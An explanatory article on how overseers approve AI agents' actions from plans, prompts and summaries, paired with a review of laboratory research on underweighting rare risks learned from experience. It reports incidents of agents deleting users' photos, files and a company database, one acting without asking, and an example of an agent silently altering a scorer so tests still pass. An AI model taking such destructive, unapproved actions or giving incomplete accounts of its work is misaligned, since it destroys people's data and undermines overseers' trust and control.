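# Judging AI agents' actions from descriptions instead of experienced outcomes

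## What an overseer sees, and two ways of learning about risk

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on someone's computer. Partway through a job, it may ask to delete some old files. The person in charge reads a one-line description and clicks "approve". Suppose that in 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody ever misses the files, and that in the remaining case somebody needed them. The person has judged the deletion from the description. Any consequences come later, often out of the person's sight, and there are nearly always none worth noticing.

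An overseer of an AI agent is anyone who approves, rejects or rates the agent's planned or completed actions. Overseers read about actions far more often than they experience the results. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have compared people who read about a risk with people who learn about it from outcomes, and have found that the two groups choose differently. This difference may help predict which mistakes overseers make.

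The opening case is invented, but the venture capitalist Nick Davidov reported a similar one in February 2026. He had asked Claude Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that works with a user's files, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it had identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. He then found that a folder with 15 years of family photos, which he had not agreed to delete, was also gone. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photos at over 15,000. Davidov said the agent had deleted the folder by accident while renaming things, using a text command that bypasses the Trash. He recovered the photos only because Apple keeps files that vanish from its iCloud Drive for 30 days. The story rests on Davidov's own account, so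 the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* uses the word "allegedly".

### Plans, prompts and summaries

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent as a large language model (a program trained on text that produces text) joined to an "action layer". The model interprets a user's goal and breaks it into steps, which the action layer carries out by running code, editing files or using online services. Unlike a chatbot's bad advice, an agent's bad step can do damage without a person acting on it.

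*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test to pick 30 products for a survey. A system had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, break a broad goal into subgoals, change its surroundings (in practice, have write access to a computer) and cope with new, loosely worded tasks. Much of the trouble starts with loose wording, because a user who says "tidy this up" leaves the agent to decide what counts as mess. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. Errors can enter both when the agent turns the goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into action.

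An overseer can look into that gap at several points, starting with the plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode that users can switch on in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In this mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a proposal, but it normally cannot edit anything until the user approves. Changing course is easiest at this stage because nothing has happened yet, but for the same reason a plan reveals little about consequences. The line "Remove outdated build files", for example, doesn't specify which files the agent will later count as outdated. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as the wrong folder name in a command. The agent may also revise its approach once work begins, so that it no longer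 quite matches the plan the overseer approved.

A permission prompt appears immediately before a single action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The prompt can be more precise than the agent's plan because it can show the exact command about to run. But the command's effect depends on facts outside the command, such as what a folder contains, who else relies on it and whether a backup exists. An overseer who knows these facts can predict the effect from the command; otherwise they have to guess or check.

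The same review also warns that an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users not to expect to check every command, but to watch for unexpected patterns, such as access to files they never mentioned. Permanent deletion is an exception, because Cowork always asks first and the user must select "Allow".

Products differ in which actions require the user's approval. Of the 30 that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, three ask for explicit confirmation of sensitive operations such as file edits and commands, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. In five products, users could not easily intervene before the task was finished. Prompts are also becoming less common. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions to a mode in which a second AI model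 reviews actions in the user's place. It reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans. Agents also sometimes act without asking when they should have asked. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), this happened to PocketOS, and the rental businesses that use its service temporarily lost access to their bookings.

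Finally, the overseer reads the summary, the agent's own account of what it did. Only the summary comes late enough to cover actual consequences, or at least the early ones. Davidov received a frank one, which Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife's PC* reports from a screenshot. The agent wrote that it had made a mistake, and that its script had run a delete command on a folder it had wrongly taken to be empty. The summary was useful, but it came too late for Davidov to refuse the deletion.

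Summaries can also leave out the decision that mattered. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, study choices in long agent runs that warrant a user's attention but never get it, partly because the evidence is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. One of their examples is a clean-up at the end of a session that deletes saved data the user wanted to keep. Another is a silent defect, an error that causes no visible failure. The researchers altered a program that scored answers by exact match so that it scored them by similarity of meaning instead. Every existing test still passed, so a summary reading "all tests pass" would have been true even though the score now measured something else. A well-written explanation does not verify that the agent understood the request or that the files are in the state it reports. Test results, records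 of changed lines and transaction receipts are better evidence because they do not depend on the agent's account. Claude Code has a mode for overseers who prefer to inspect changes afterwards, though this works best for changes they can still undo.

### Reading about a risk and living with it

In *Experience and description*, Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018) define a description as a full or partial summary of a situation in symbols, which may be words, numbers or pictures. They define experience as an understanding that a person reaches by interacting with the environment and living through events.

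People can learn about a medicine's risks by reading the leaflet or by taking the drug. The leaflet lists possible side effects and how many users get each one. Someone who has taken the drug every morning for six years has swallowed about 2,200 tablets and knows what followed. The leaflet may list a reaction that affects one user in 1,000, which the long-time user has probably never had. Neither source is wrong, but they leave quite different impressions of how dangerous the drug is. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) makes nearly the same comparison, between a "fact box", a small table of a treatment's benefits and harms, and the experience of patients on strong opioids, who begin with no first-hand knowledge and over time become authorities on the drug's effects. Doctors have both the published statistics and their experience with the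 patients they have treated.

A description can tell an overseer about events they have never experienced and never will. Experience covers only what happened, and Hertwig and colleagues observe that people find it hard to learn from things that could have happened but didn't. A description also has an author, who chooses what to include. In their example, a weather forecaster who reports the day's average temperature decides, perhaps without noticing, that the average matters more than the spread. When an overseer reviews an AI agent's work, that agent has usually written the plan or summary. Mentioning an event can also make the reader give it more weight, sometimes too much. Experience needs no author and is immediately convincing, but it may consist of only a few unrepresentative cases.

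Hertwig and colleagues stress that description and experience are two ends of a continuum, and reading a description can itself be an experience. An overseer who has clicked through 300 prompts has read 300 short texts and also lived through 300 occasions on which, as far as anyone could tell, nothing broke. Second-hand experience, such as seeing a colleague lose a database, probably falls somewhere between description and experience, though Hertwig and Wulff leave open how closely watching someone else's mishap resembles having one's own.

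### Why one case in a thousand can dominate

To say that people give a rare event too much or too little weight, one needs a standard for the right amount. The usual one is expected value, the probability-weighted average: multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Hertwig and Wulff discuss a choice between a sure loss of 3 and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of losing 32 and a 90 percent chance of losing nothing. The expected value of the gamble is

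0.10 × (−32) + 0.90 × 0 = −3.2.

Over many rounds, a player who always gambles would lose 3.2 per round on average, so the sure loss of 3 is slightly better, even though gambling results in no loss nine times out of ten.

The deletion request has the same shape with a much rarer loss. Say that approving it saves one minute of work every time, and that once in 1,000 times somebody then spends a 40-hour week, or 2,400 minutes, rebuilding what has gone. (These figures are made up.) The expected value of approving is

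1 − 0.001 × 2,400 = −1.4 minutes.

Over 1,000 requests, an overseer who approves everything saves 1,000 minutes but loses 2,400, despite being right 999 times. If the lost files took only a day to rebuild, approving everything would save time overall and be sensible. A high approval rate therefore does not show on its own that an overseer is careless, since whether it is sensible depends on the size of the rare loss.

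The same arithmetic shows how long a check is worth spending time on. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *L* the time lost if it happens, *d* the chance that a careful reader spots the problem and *c* the time the reading takes. Ignoring losses from wrongly refusing harmless requests, a check saves *p* × *d* × *L* − *c* on average. Before subtracting reading time, an overseer who would catch half of the bad deletions saves 0.001 × 0.5 × 2,400 = 1.2 minutes per request, so reading is worthwhile if it takes less than 72 seconds. If the overseer would catch none of them, any time spent reading is wasted.

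Suppose one request in 20 also contains a trivial slip, such as a badly named file, that takes two minutes to fix. The slips account for an average loss of 0.1 minutes per request, compared with 2.4 for the bad deletions. The deletions make up about 2 percent of the errors but 96 percent of the expected loss. An overseer could catch every slip and look diligent while preventing almost none of the damage. Passi and Singh argue that agents that work correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent and failures become harder to notice, so making the agent more reliable does not remove the difficulty.

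An agent can do a lot of real damage quickly. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent doing the routine job of rebuilding a test environment. It treated pointers to other locations on the disk as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. The project's recorded history was also unrecoverable. A request to "rebuild the test environment" would have given an overseer no hint that this could happen. Whether an action can be undone matters as much as how much it affects. When Anthropic graded the harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, it put a fully reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file, at 0 and irreversible harm to a whole company at 10.

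Expected value is a rough standard, because nobody can say how many minutes a family's photographs are worth. Outside invented examples, the overseer also doesn't know that the probability is one in 1,000, and has to estimate it from what they read or from how earlier approvals turned out.

### Which way the error runs

Does the way an overseer learns about outcomes change which actions they approve? If so, does it lead them to approve too many or refuse too many?

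In laboratory studies, people who read a complete list of outcomes with the probability of each tend to choose as if the rare outcome counted for more than its probability warrants. When they have met the outcomes one at a time, they tend to give the rare one too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. The result for pure description is the opposite of what one might expect of people who only read about an agent's actions, which is that they would overlook a rare disaster.

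The result may not apply to the opening case, although taken at face value it would predict that overseers refuse too often because they are put off by remote dangers they have only read about. The line on the screen mentioned some old files but listed no outcomes or probabilities, and the person reading it may well have approved a dozen like it that morning.

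## The description-experience gap in the laboratory

To compare reading about a risk with experiencing it, an experimenter has to know the exact size of the risk. Nobody knows the true probability that an agent's clean-up command will delete something important, so psychologists use gambles for small sums of money. One group reads a full description of two options, such as the sure loss of 3 and the 10 percent chance of losing 32 from the previous section. The other group sees two unmarked buttons on a screen and has to click them to learn their outcomes. Both groups have the same options, so any difference in their choices must come from how they learned about the options or which outcomes they happened to see.

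### Three ways to learn by clicking

In the sampling paradigm, people explore before they choose. They click either button as often as they like, in any order, and each click shows one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. Five clicks on the risky button might show 0, 0, 0, −32 and 0. These draws don't affect their earnings. Once people feel they have seen enough, they pick one button and play it for real money.

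In the partial-feedback paradigm, every click wins or loses money, and people see the result only for the button they pressed. *Description- versus experience-based choice* notes that these experiments usually run for many rounds, 400 in one early case. People have to balance learning about the buttons against earning money, and someone who stops pressing a button after an early loss may never discover that the loss was unusual.

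Full feedback removes that difficulty. Every click still counts, but the screen then shows the outcome of the chosen button and what the other would have paid, so people learn about both equally fast whichever they press.

An overseer's work is closest to partial feedback. Each approval takes effect, and an overseer who refuses a deletion doesn't find out whether it would have done harm. Few overseers get to sample, which would mean running a command repeatedly on a copy of the system before deciding whether to allow it on the real one.

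### Six problems and 100 students

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) established the sampling paradigm as the standard test. The experiment recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the options and half sampled them. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage in the table below is based on 25 people. Each student received $4.50 for turning up, plus or minus 2 cents a point, so the worst outcome, losing 32 points, cost 64 cents.

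| Option with the higher expected value | Other option | Rare event | Chose the first option after reading | Chose the first option after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
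| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing (20%) | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

The choice between losing 3 for sure and risking a loss of 32 is the one most like an approval decision. Of the 25 students who read about it, 16 accepted the small certain loss to avoid the rare large one, compared with only 7 of the 25 who had sampled the buttons.

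Experience sometimes made people more cautious. When the gamble was an 80 percent chance of losing 4, students who had sampled were twice as likely as readers to take the sure loss. The rare event in that problem was avoiding the loss. In all six problems, the samplers chose as if the rare outcome, good or bad, mattered less than it did to the readers. For overseers, the rare event is normally harm, so the same tendency would lead them to approve too many actions.

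The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every problem except the second. The samplers made a median of only 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button.

The table is stronger evidence that the groups differ than that readers gave rare events too much weight. Only 48 percent of readers chose the 10 percent chance of winning 32, even though it had the higher expected value. If they had overweighted the rare prize, most should have chosen it, as people generally did in earlier studies. The evidence for overweighting in described choices comes from a much larger body of work, most of it built around prospect theory.

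### How much a described 10 percent counts

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. It replaces each outcome's probability in the expected-value calculation with a decision weight, which is the influence that outcome has on the choice. Researchers infer these weights from people's choices, without asking how likely they think each outcome is.

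Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory under the name cumulative prospect theory. For a gamble with a single possible loss of probability *p*, the weight of that loss is

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ).

The parameter δ (delta) sets how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If it were 1, every weight would equal its probability. The 1992 estimate for losses was 0.69. For a 10 percent chance of a loss, 0.1^0.69 is 0.204 and 0.9^0.69 is 0.930, which add up to 1.134. Raising 1.134 to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.200, so the weight is

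w(0.10) = 0.204 / 1.200 ≈ 0.17.

A described 10 percent chance of a loss thus counts as if it were 17 percent. By the same calculation, a 1 percent chance counts as about 4 percent, and an 80 percent chance as only about 67 percent.

These weights fit the Technion readers' choices in both loss problems. At a weight of 0.17, the possible loss of 32 counts as 0.17 × 32 = 5.4, which is clearly worse than losing 3 for sure. An 80 percent chance of losing 4 counts as 0.67 × 4 = 2.7, which is slightly better than losing 3. Most readers avoided the first gamble and took the second. Tversky and Kahneman also assume that each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before, which changes the figures but not which option is better. Overweighting small probabilities also helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

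For the samplers, the weighting must be the opposite. If every unit of loss hurts equally, they would prefer risking a loss of 32 to losing 3 only if they gave the large loss a weight below 3/32, or about 0.09. Someone who has drawn a few zeros and never seen the −32 may give it no weight, and such limited sampling explains much of the gap.

### When every click counts

The samplers' choices may also reflect a common habit. People often gamble to escape a sure loss and play safe when they stand to gain, however they judge the probabilities. In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev published an experiment that helps to separate this habit from underweighting. Their participants chose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons and saw the result after each click.

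Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, point out that underweighting of the rare outcome fits the results of four choice problems. When one button gave a sure loss of 3 and the other a 10 percent chance of losing 32, people chose the gamble 60 percent of the time over 400 rounds. When the amounts were gains, they chose it only 28 percent of the time. Two more problems, of 200 rounds each, set a certain 9 against a 90 percent chance of 10, so the rare event was getting 0. In these, people gambled more with gains (56 percent) than with losses (37 percent). A habit of gambling more with losses than with gains would explain the first two results but not the last two.

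The 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues used problems from this earlier work. Choices after free sampling closely matched those in the repeated game, with a correlation of 0.93 across the problems. People therefore neglected rare events when they made a single choice after a few free draws, much as they did over hundreds of paid decisions.

Barron and Yechiam then asked whether people who neglect a rare loss also believe it is unlikely. They gave 24 Technion students 100 rounds with full feedback. One button always took away 3 points, and the other had a 15 percent chance of taking away 20, so the average loss was the same. After each choice from round 51 on, the students also estimated how likely the 20-point loss was to appear on the next round.

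Over the whole game, the students chose the gamble 74 percent of the time, rising to 80 percent in the second half. Yet on average they estimated the loss's probability at 27 percent, although they had seen it about 16 percent of the time. Fifteen of the 24 overestimated the loss's probability but chose as if the loss were rarer than it was. A second experiment, with 40 students, had no zero outcomes and paid them for one randomly selected round. They picked the riskier button about 80 percent of the time and again overestimated the probability of the rare outcome.

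Students' beliefs still had some influence, since in most rounds those who thought the loss more likely were less inclined to gamble. But an overseer could sincerely say that an agent might well delete the wrong folder and keep approving its actions as if it never would. A survey of how risky overseers consider their agents may therefore not reliably predict which actions they will approve.

### How large the gap is

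Twenty-five students per problem is a small sample for a general claim. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, gathered 80 data sets from experiments that used the sampling paradigm and obtained the original choice-by-choice records for nearly all of them. These covered 45,239 choices by 4,400 people who had sampled and 31,353 choices by 2,208 people who had read descriptions.

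They scored the gap as positive when people gave the rare event less weight after sampling than after reading a description. With a rare loss, for example, the score is positive if samplers take the gamble more often than readers do. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, and 21 of the 33 data sets that allowed this comparison showed a gap in the expected direction. They also counted how many choices agreed with prospect theory's weights. Agreement was 13.4 percentage points lower after sampling, and 29 of 35 data sets showed a difference in that direction. Correcting for studies that might have gone unpublished did not change the results.

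The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of choice. According to Hertwig and Wulff, it averages 18.7 points when one option is safe and the other risky, but only 7 points when both are risky. The 2018 paper itself gives slightly different figures of about 20 points for a risky against a safe option and, depending on the measure, 2.1 or 7.5 points for two risky ones. When both options are risky, each may contain a rare event, and neglecting both events can leave the options comparing much as they did before.

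Refusing an agent's request usually has a small and fairly predictable downside, such as a minute spent doing the job by hand, so an approval decision is closer to a choice between a risky and a safe option, where the gap is large. For a rare loss, a gap of 18.7 points means that about 19 more people in every 100 take the gamble after sampling than after reading. That difference would matter a good deal to a company with hundreds of overseers, but it is little help in predicting what any one of them will do.

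Hertwig and Wulff report an average gap of 13.3 points for events with a probability of 5 percent or lower. This is smaller than 18.7 because it pools choices that include a safe option with choices between two risky options, which made up most of the data. When one option was safe, Wulff and colleagues found a larger gap for rarer events: 23.5 points for those with probabilities of roughly 15 percent or less, compared with about 17 for the more common of the rare events. The lower average therefore does not mean that the gap closes as events become very rare.

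In a much smaller group of partial-feedback studies, which are closer to an overseer's position, the gap was about 23 points for choices between a risky and a safe option and 8 for choices between two risky ones. It was therefore at least as large when every choice counted. In the sampling studies, paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference to the gap. The gap shrank somewhat as people worked through more problems.

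### Coin tosses, extreme losses and rarer harms

People can choose differently from descriptions than from experience even when none of the outcomes are rare. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, had students choose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always won 20 points, and another had an even chance of winning 40 or nothing. Two more doors offered the same amounts as losses. The same students also made these choices from written descriptions with pie charts.

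The 56 students in the analysis avoided risk with gains and gambled with losses when they chose from descriptions. When they chose from experience, they gambled with gains and avoided the risky door if it could lose them 40. The difference remained in a second experiment, in which 27 students first learned the doors' outcomes and then chose without further feedback. Underweighting of rare events can't explain the difference, because each outcome came up half the time. The result is also evidence against the idea that experience makes people careless about losses. An overseer who has worked with an agent that fails about half the time might be warier of it than one who has only read its failure rate.

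One explanation is that people remember extreme outcomes, meaning the best or worst they have met in that setting, especially well. In the coin-toss game, the worst possible outcome was the loss of 40. A serious agent failure is usually both extreme and rare. When people learn from experience, they tend to give more weight to extreme outcomes and less to rare ones, so the two tendencies have opposite effects on how they judge such a failure.

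Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, tested outcomes that were both rare and extreme with 250 participants and full feedback. One group chose between a door that always lost them 4 points and a door with a 10 percent chance of losing them 40, the worst outcome in the game. In the second half of the session, they chose the risky door 79.1 percent of the time. The other group had a comparable choice in which the rare bad outcome was not extreme. They could take a certain gain of 36 points, or a 90 percent chance of 40 and a 10 percent chance of nothing. They took the risk 91.3 percent of the time.

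Making the rare outcome extreme therefore reduced risk-taking by about 12 points, but a large majority still gambled. Mason and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simple simulation in which a person recalls three past outcomes and picks the option with the better average, provided that extreme outcomes were slightly more likely to be recalled. If this carries over to agents, one memorable disaster would make overseers somewhat more careful without cancelling the effect of many uneventful approvals. But the worst loss in the game was only ten times the safe one, while the rare loss in the invented deletion example was 2,400 times the minute that an approval saves.

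The probabilities also differ widely. Hertwig and colleagues counted anything up to 20 percent as rare, a limit they called somewhat arbitrary, and the rarest event in their six problems had a probability of 2.5 percent. The bad deletion in the example happens once in 1,000 times, which is 25 times rarer. In the meta-analysis, the gap widened as events became rarer, which suggests that people who learn from experience would neglect the bad deletion at least as much as the rare events in the experiments.

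Even the direction of the error is uncertain for people who read a description. The 1992 formula gives a one-in-1,000 chance a weight of about 0.008, eight times the actual probability. But Tversky and Kahneman warn that the function does not behave well near its ends, and that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether. An overseer told that a deletion has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying a week's work might refuse it when approving would be sensible, or might treat the chance as zero and approve, like a colleague who has never seen a deletion go wrong.

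## Why rare events met in experience count too little

A colleague who has never seen a deletion go wrong may not have approved enough of them for that to happen. People can remember everything they have seen, weigh it sensibly and still neglect a rare harm because it has not happened to them yet. This is sampling error, the difference between how often an event turns up in someone's own experience and how often it happens in the long run. It is the simplest explanation of the description-experience gap, and psychologists have argued since 2006 about whether it accounts for all of it.

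### How often a rare event fails to appear

Suppose an event has probability *p* on every trial, and one trial has no effect on the next. The chance of never meeting the event in *n* trials is

(1 − p)^n.

If an action does harm 1 percent of the time, 60.5 percent of overseers who approve it 50 times will see no harm, because 0.99^50 is 0.605. If an action causes a bad deletion once in 1,000 times, 74 percent of overseers will see none in 300 approvals, and 37 percent will see none in 1,000. An overseer needs about 2,995 approvals for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

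Hertwig and Wulff apply the same formula to doctors who give the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. If two children in 10,000 have a seizure as a side effect, a doctor has to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing a seizure, and 23,024 to have a 99 percent chance. An agent's errors may be even easier to miss because they may not be independent. An agent that misreads one folder may misread it every time, so the harm falls repeatedly on a few overseers while the rest see none of it.

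Sampling error also affects people who have met the event. With a 10 percent event and 20 draws, the expected number of appearances is two. About 39 percent of people see the event less often than that, 29 percent see it exactly twice and 32 percent see it more often. The average across everyone is still two, because some of those who see it too often see it far too often. Statisticians measure this lopsidedness as skewness, which for *n* draws is

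(1 − 2p) / √(n × p × (1 − p)).

Over 20 draws, the number of times a person sees an event has a skewness of about 0.6 if the event has a one-in-10 chance per draw, but about 7 if the chance is one in 1,000. With the rarer event, 98 percent of people never see it. The other 2 percent see it at least once, so the rate they observe is at least 50 times the true rate. Most overseers who have seen few outcomes will therefore probably be relaxed, and a few will be much too alarmed.

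People in laboratory studies often sample too few times to see a rare outcome. Wulff and colleagues found that people who could stop sampling whenever they liked took a median of 20 draws across both options, or 14 when one option was safe. In 36 percent of cases, people chose without having seen every possible outcome.

### Fox and Hadar's objection

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that the 2004 experiment by Hertwig and colleagues did not call for a new theory of choice. They illustrated this with a choice between two buttons, one with a 2.5 percent chance of paying 32 and the other with a 25 percent chance of paying 3. If 100 people draw eight times from each button, about 82 will see only zeros from the first, and about 10 will see only zeros from the second. About 73 people will therefore seem to face a choice between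 a button that pays nothing and one that sometimes pays 3. If they pick the second, the experimenter records that they underweighted the rare prize, even though they never saw it.

A rare event might count too little because people see it too rarely, misjudge how often they saw it, or judge that correctly but still give it too little weight. To separate these explanations, Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen. They then put those frequencies into prospect theory's formulas, which overweight small probabilities. In every problem, most choices agreed with the theory's predictions.

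Fox and Hadar also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University, who made choices and estimated the probabilities. Their estimates closely followed the observed frequencies, with a median correlation of 0.97. Sixty percent of choices contradicted prospect theory when Fox and Hadar applied it to the true probabilities, but 63 percent agreed with it when they used the students' own estimates.

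This is good evidence that sampling error produced much of the original gap, but weaker evidence that samplers overweight the rare events they see. Someone who has drawn only zeros from one button will prefer the other under almost any theory, so we can't tell from those choices how the person weighs a rare event. A 63 percent success rate is also modest when guessing would get half the choices right. A better test is to give people samples in which the rare event's frequency matches its true probability.

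### Fairer samples

Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008), in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, gave the six problems from 2004 to three groups of students in Basel. The 44 students in the first group sampled freely for small stakes. The 39 in the second did too, but each point was worth ten times as much. The 40 in the third had to draw 100 times before choosing. Another 110 students read descriptions instead.

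| Group | Median draws | Samples without the rare event | Chose the option that the rare event favours | Took a sure loss of 3 over a 10% chance of losing 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read descriptions | – | – | 59% | 37% |
| Small stakes | 11 | 50% | 34% | 11% |
| Tenfold stakes | 33 | 25% | 46% | 36% |
| 100 draws required | 100 | 10% | 44% | 30% |

The fourth column measures how much the rare event influenced choices. A rare prize favours the gamble that offers it, and a rare loss favours the alternative. The gap between readers and people who drew outcomes was 25 percentage points with small stakes and 13 with larger ones. If sampling error were the whole cause, the gap should have shrunk again when people drew 100 times, but it was 15 points. Averaging the absolute differences over the six problems gives 27, 13 and 17 points, in the same order. Misjudging how often the rare events had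 appeared can't explain the remaining gap either, because the students slightly overestimated their frequency.

The last column, which shows the choice most like an approval decision, is less clear. The gap there fell from 26 points to 1 and then 7, too small to distinguish from chance with groups of this size. One reason is that most of the Basel readers also took the gamble, whereas most readers in 2004 had refused it. The gap that remained with larger samples in this experiment came largely from the other problems.

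Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009), in *Are Probabilities Overweighted or Underweighted When Rare Outcomes Are Experienced (Rarely)?*, controlled the samples more tightly by requiring 40 draws and making the outcomes appear in proportion to their probabilities. People still chose as if the rare event counted too little, and Ungemach and colleagues concluded that the existing explanations were not sufficient. But the participants didn't know that their samples were representative, and might reasonably have doubted it.

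Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, found that people gave a rare event less weight after experiencing it than after reading about it, even without sampling error. They told students in the Boston area that each of two boxes held 100 balls, and had them draw every ball from both before choosing a box for one final draw. Most students kept a written tally, so they had the same information as people who read the probabilities. Barron and Ursino had also adjusted the prizes beforehand until each student found the two boxes about equally attractive. After reading a description, 56 percent chose the box with the rare large prize, compared with 38 percent after drawing every ball.

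Aydogan and Gao (2020), in *Experience and rationality under risk*, used a similar design with 89 students in Rotterdam and boxes of 20 balls. They first measured how much each student valued different sums of money, which let them estimate decision weights directly. Rare outcomes again counted for less after sampling than after reading. Readers gave a 5 percent chance too much weight, while samplers showed no clear bias. Samplers tended to underweight a 10 percent chance, but the evidence was inconclusive. Prospect theory's usual pattern of overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones was still the most common among samplers, at 42 percent, compared with 51 percent of readers.

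Barron and Ursino's result doesn't contradict this, because they measured only the difference between people who sampled outcomes and people who read descriptions of them. So someone who has seen a complete and fair sample may weigh a rare event about right, while someone who has read a description gives it too much weight. But both experiments involved only gains and a single final choice, so they provide little evidence about an overseer who repeatedly faces a possible loss.

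Aydogan and Gao also explain how free sampling can make a group appear to underweight a rare event when none of its members do. Suppose everyone draws five times from a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a loss, and half see the loss once and half never see it. The first half saw the loss in 20 percent of their draws, which counts as about 26 percent under the 1992 formula for losses. The others give the loss no weight. The group's average weight is 13 percent, below the 17 percent for people who read about a 10 percent chance, even though everyone applied the same formula to what they saw.

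For repeated choices, the case against sampling error is stronger. Barron and Ursino looked again at the 400-round game in which people could lose 3 for sure or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. They kept only the 11 of 24 players who had met the large loss about as often as expected. These players took the gamble 67 percent of the time, slightly more than the 60 percent for the whole group. Sampling error also cannot explain the 100-round game in which 24 students gambled 74 percent of the time, because everyone saw the same prepared sequence with exactly 15 large losses.

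### What happened lately

Hertwig and colleagues had offered recency as a second explanation in 2004. Later draws influenced choices more than earlier ones. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws a person saw, so it usually has little influence.

Hau and colleagues describe a simple model of how this might work. After each draw, a person updates their opinion of a button:

new value = (1 − v) × old value + v × latest outcome, where v = (1/t)^w.

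Here *t* is the number of draws so far, and *w* controls how much weight recent outcomes get. If *w* is 1, the result is the ordinary average. If *w* is below 1, later outcomes count for more.

Suppose someone tries a gamble ten times and draws nine zeros and one −32. The ordinary average is −3.2, slightly worse than a sure loss of 3. With *w* at 0.5 (a value chosen for illustration), the gamble's value is −10.1 if the −32 came last, but only −1.6 if it came fifth. In six of the ten possible positions, the gamble looks better than the sure loss. Someone who updates in this way overreacts briefly after a disaster and underreacts the rest of the time.

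Driving may be an example. Hertwig and Wulff cite a study of young drivers who made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns after a severe collision. The change lasted at least two months. Risky driving increased again in the third month but stayed below its earlier level.

In sampling experiments, however, Wulff and colleagues found a recency effect only when people could decide when to stop. People may stop once the latest draws make one button look clearly better. Those draws would then match the choice even if memory does not favour recent events.

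Ordinary recency also doesn't explain how people respond to a rare event when they choose repeatedly. In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015) studied a pattern in which the event's influence falls, rises and then falls again. Erev writes in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* that people respond least to a rare, extreme outcome three rounds after it happens and most 11 to 16 rounds after.

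Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found the same low point in new data from 110 people, each of whom played one of four games. In one game, one button always gave 0 points, while the other gave 1 point 90 percent of the time and lost 10 points the other 10 percent. The second button lost 0.1 points a round on average, yet people chose it 71 percent of the time. They were most likely to choose it three rounds after seeing it lose 10 points.

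Players' immediate reactions to a loss were also odd. As one would expect, players who had just lost 10 points switched to the safe button more often than those who had just won, 33 percent of the time compared with 22 percent. But players who had been on the safe button when the gamble lost 10 points switched to the gamble 58 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent when it had just won. Surprise seems to make people change what they are doing, even when the surprise is a loss they avoided.

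Two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also underweighted rare events in these games. However, they mostly reacted to the last round, and their choices showed no wave. Similar average choices can therefore come from different processes, so researchers look at the order of choices as well as the totals.

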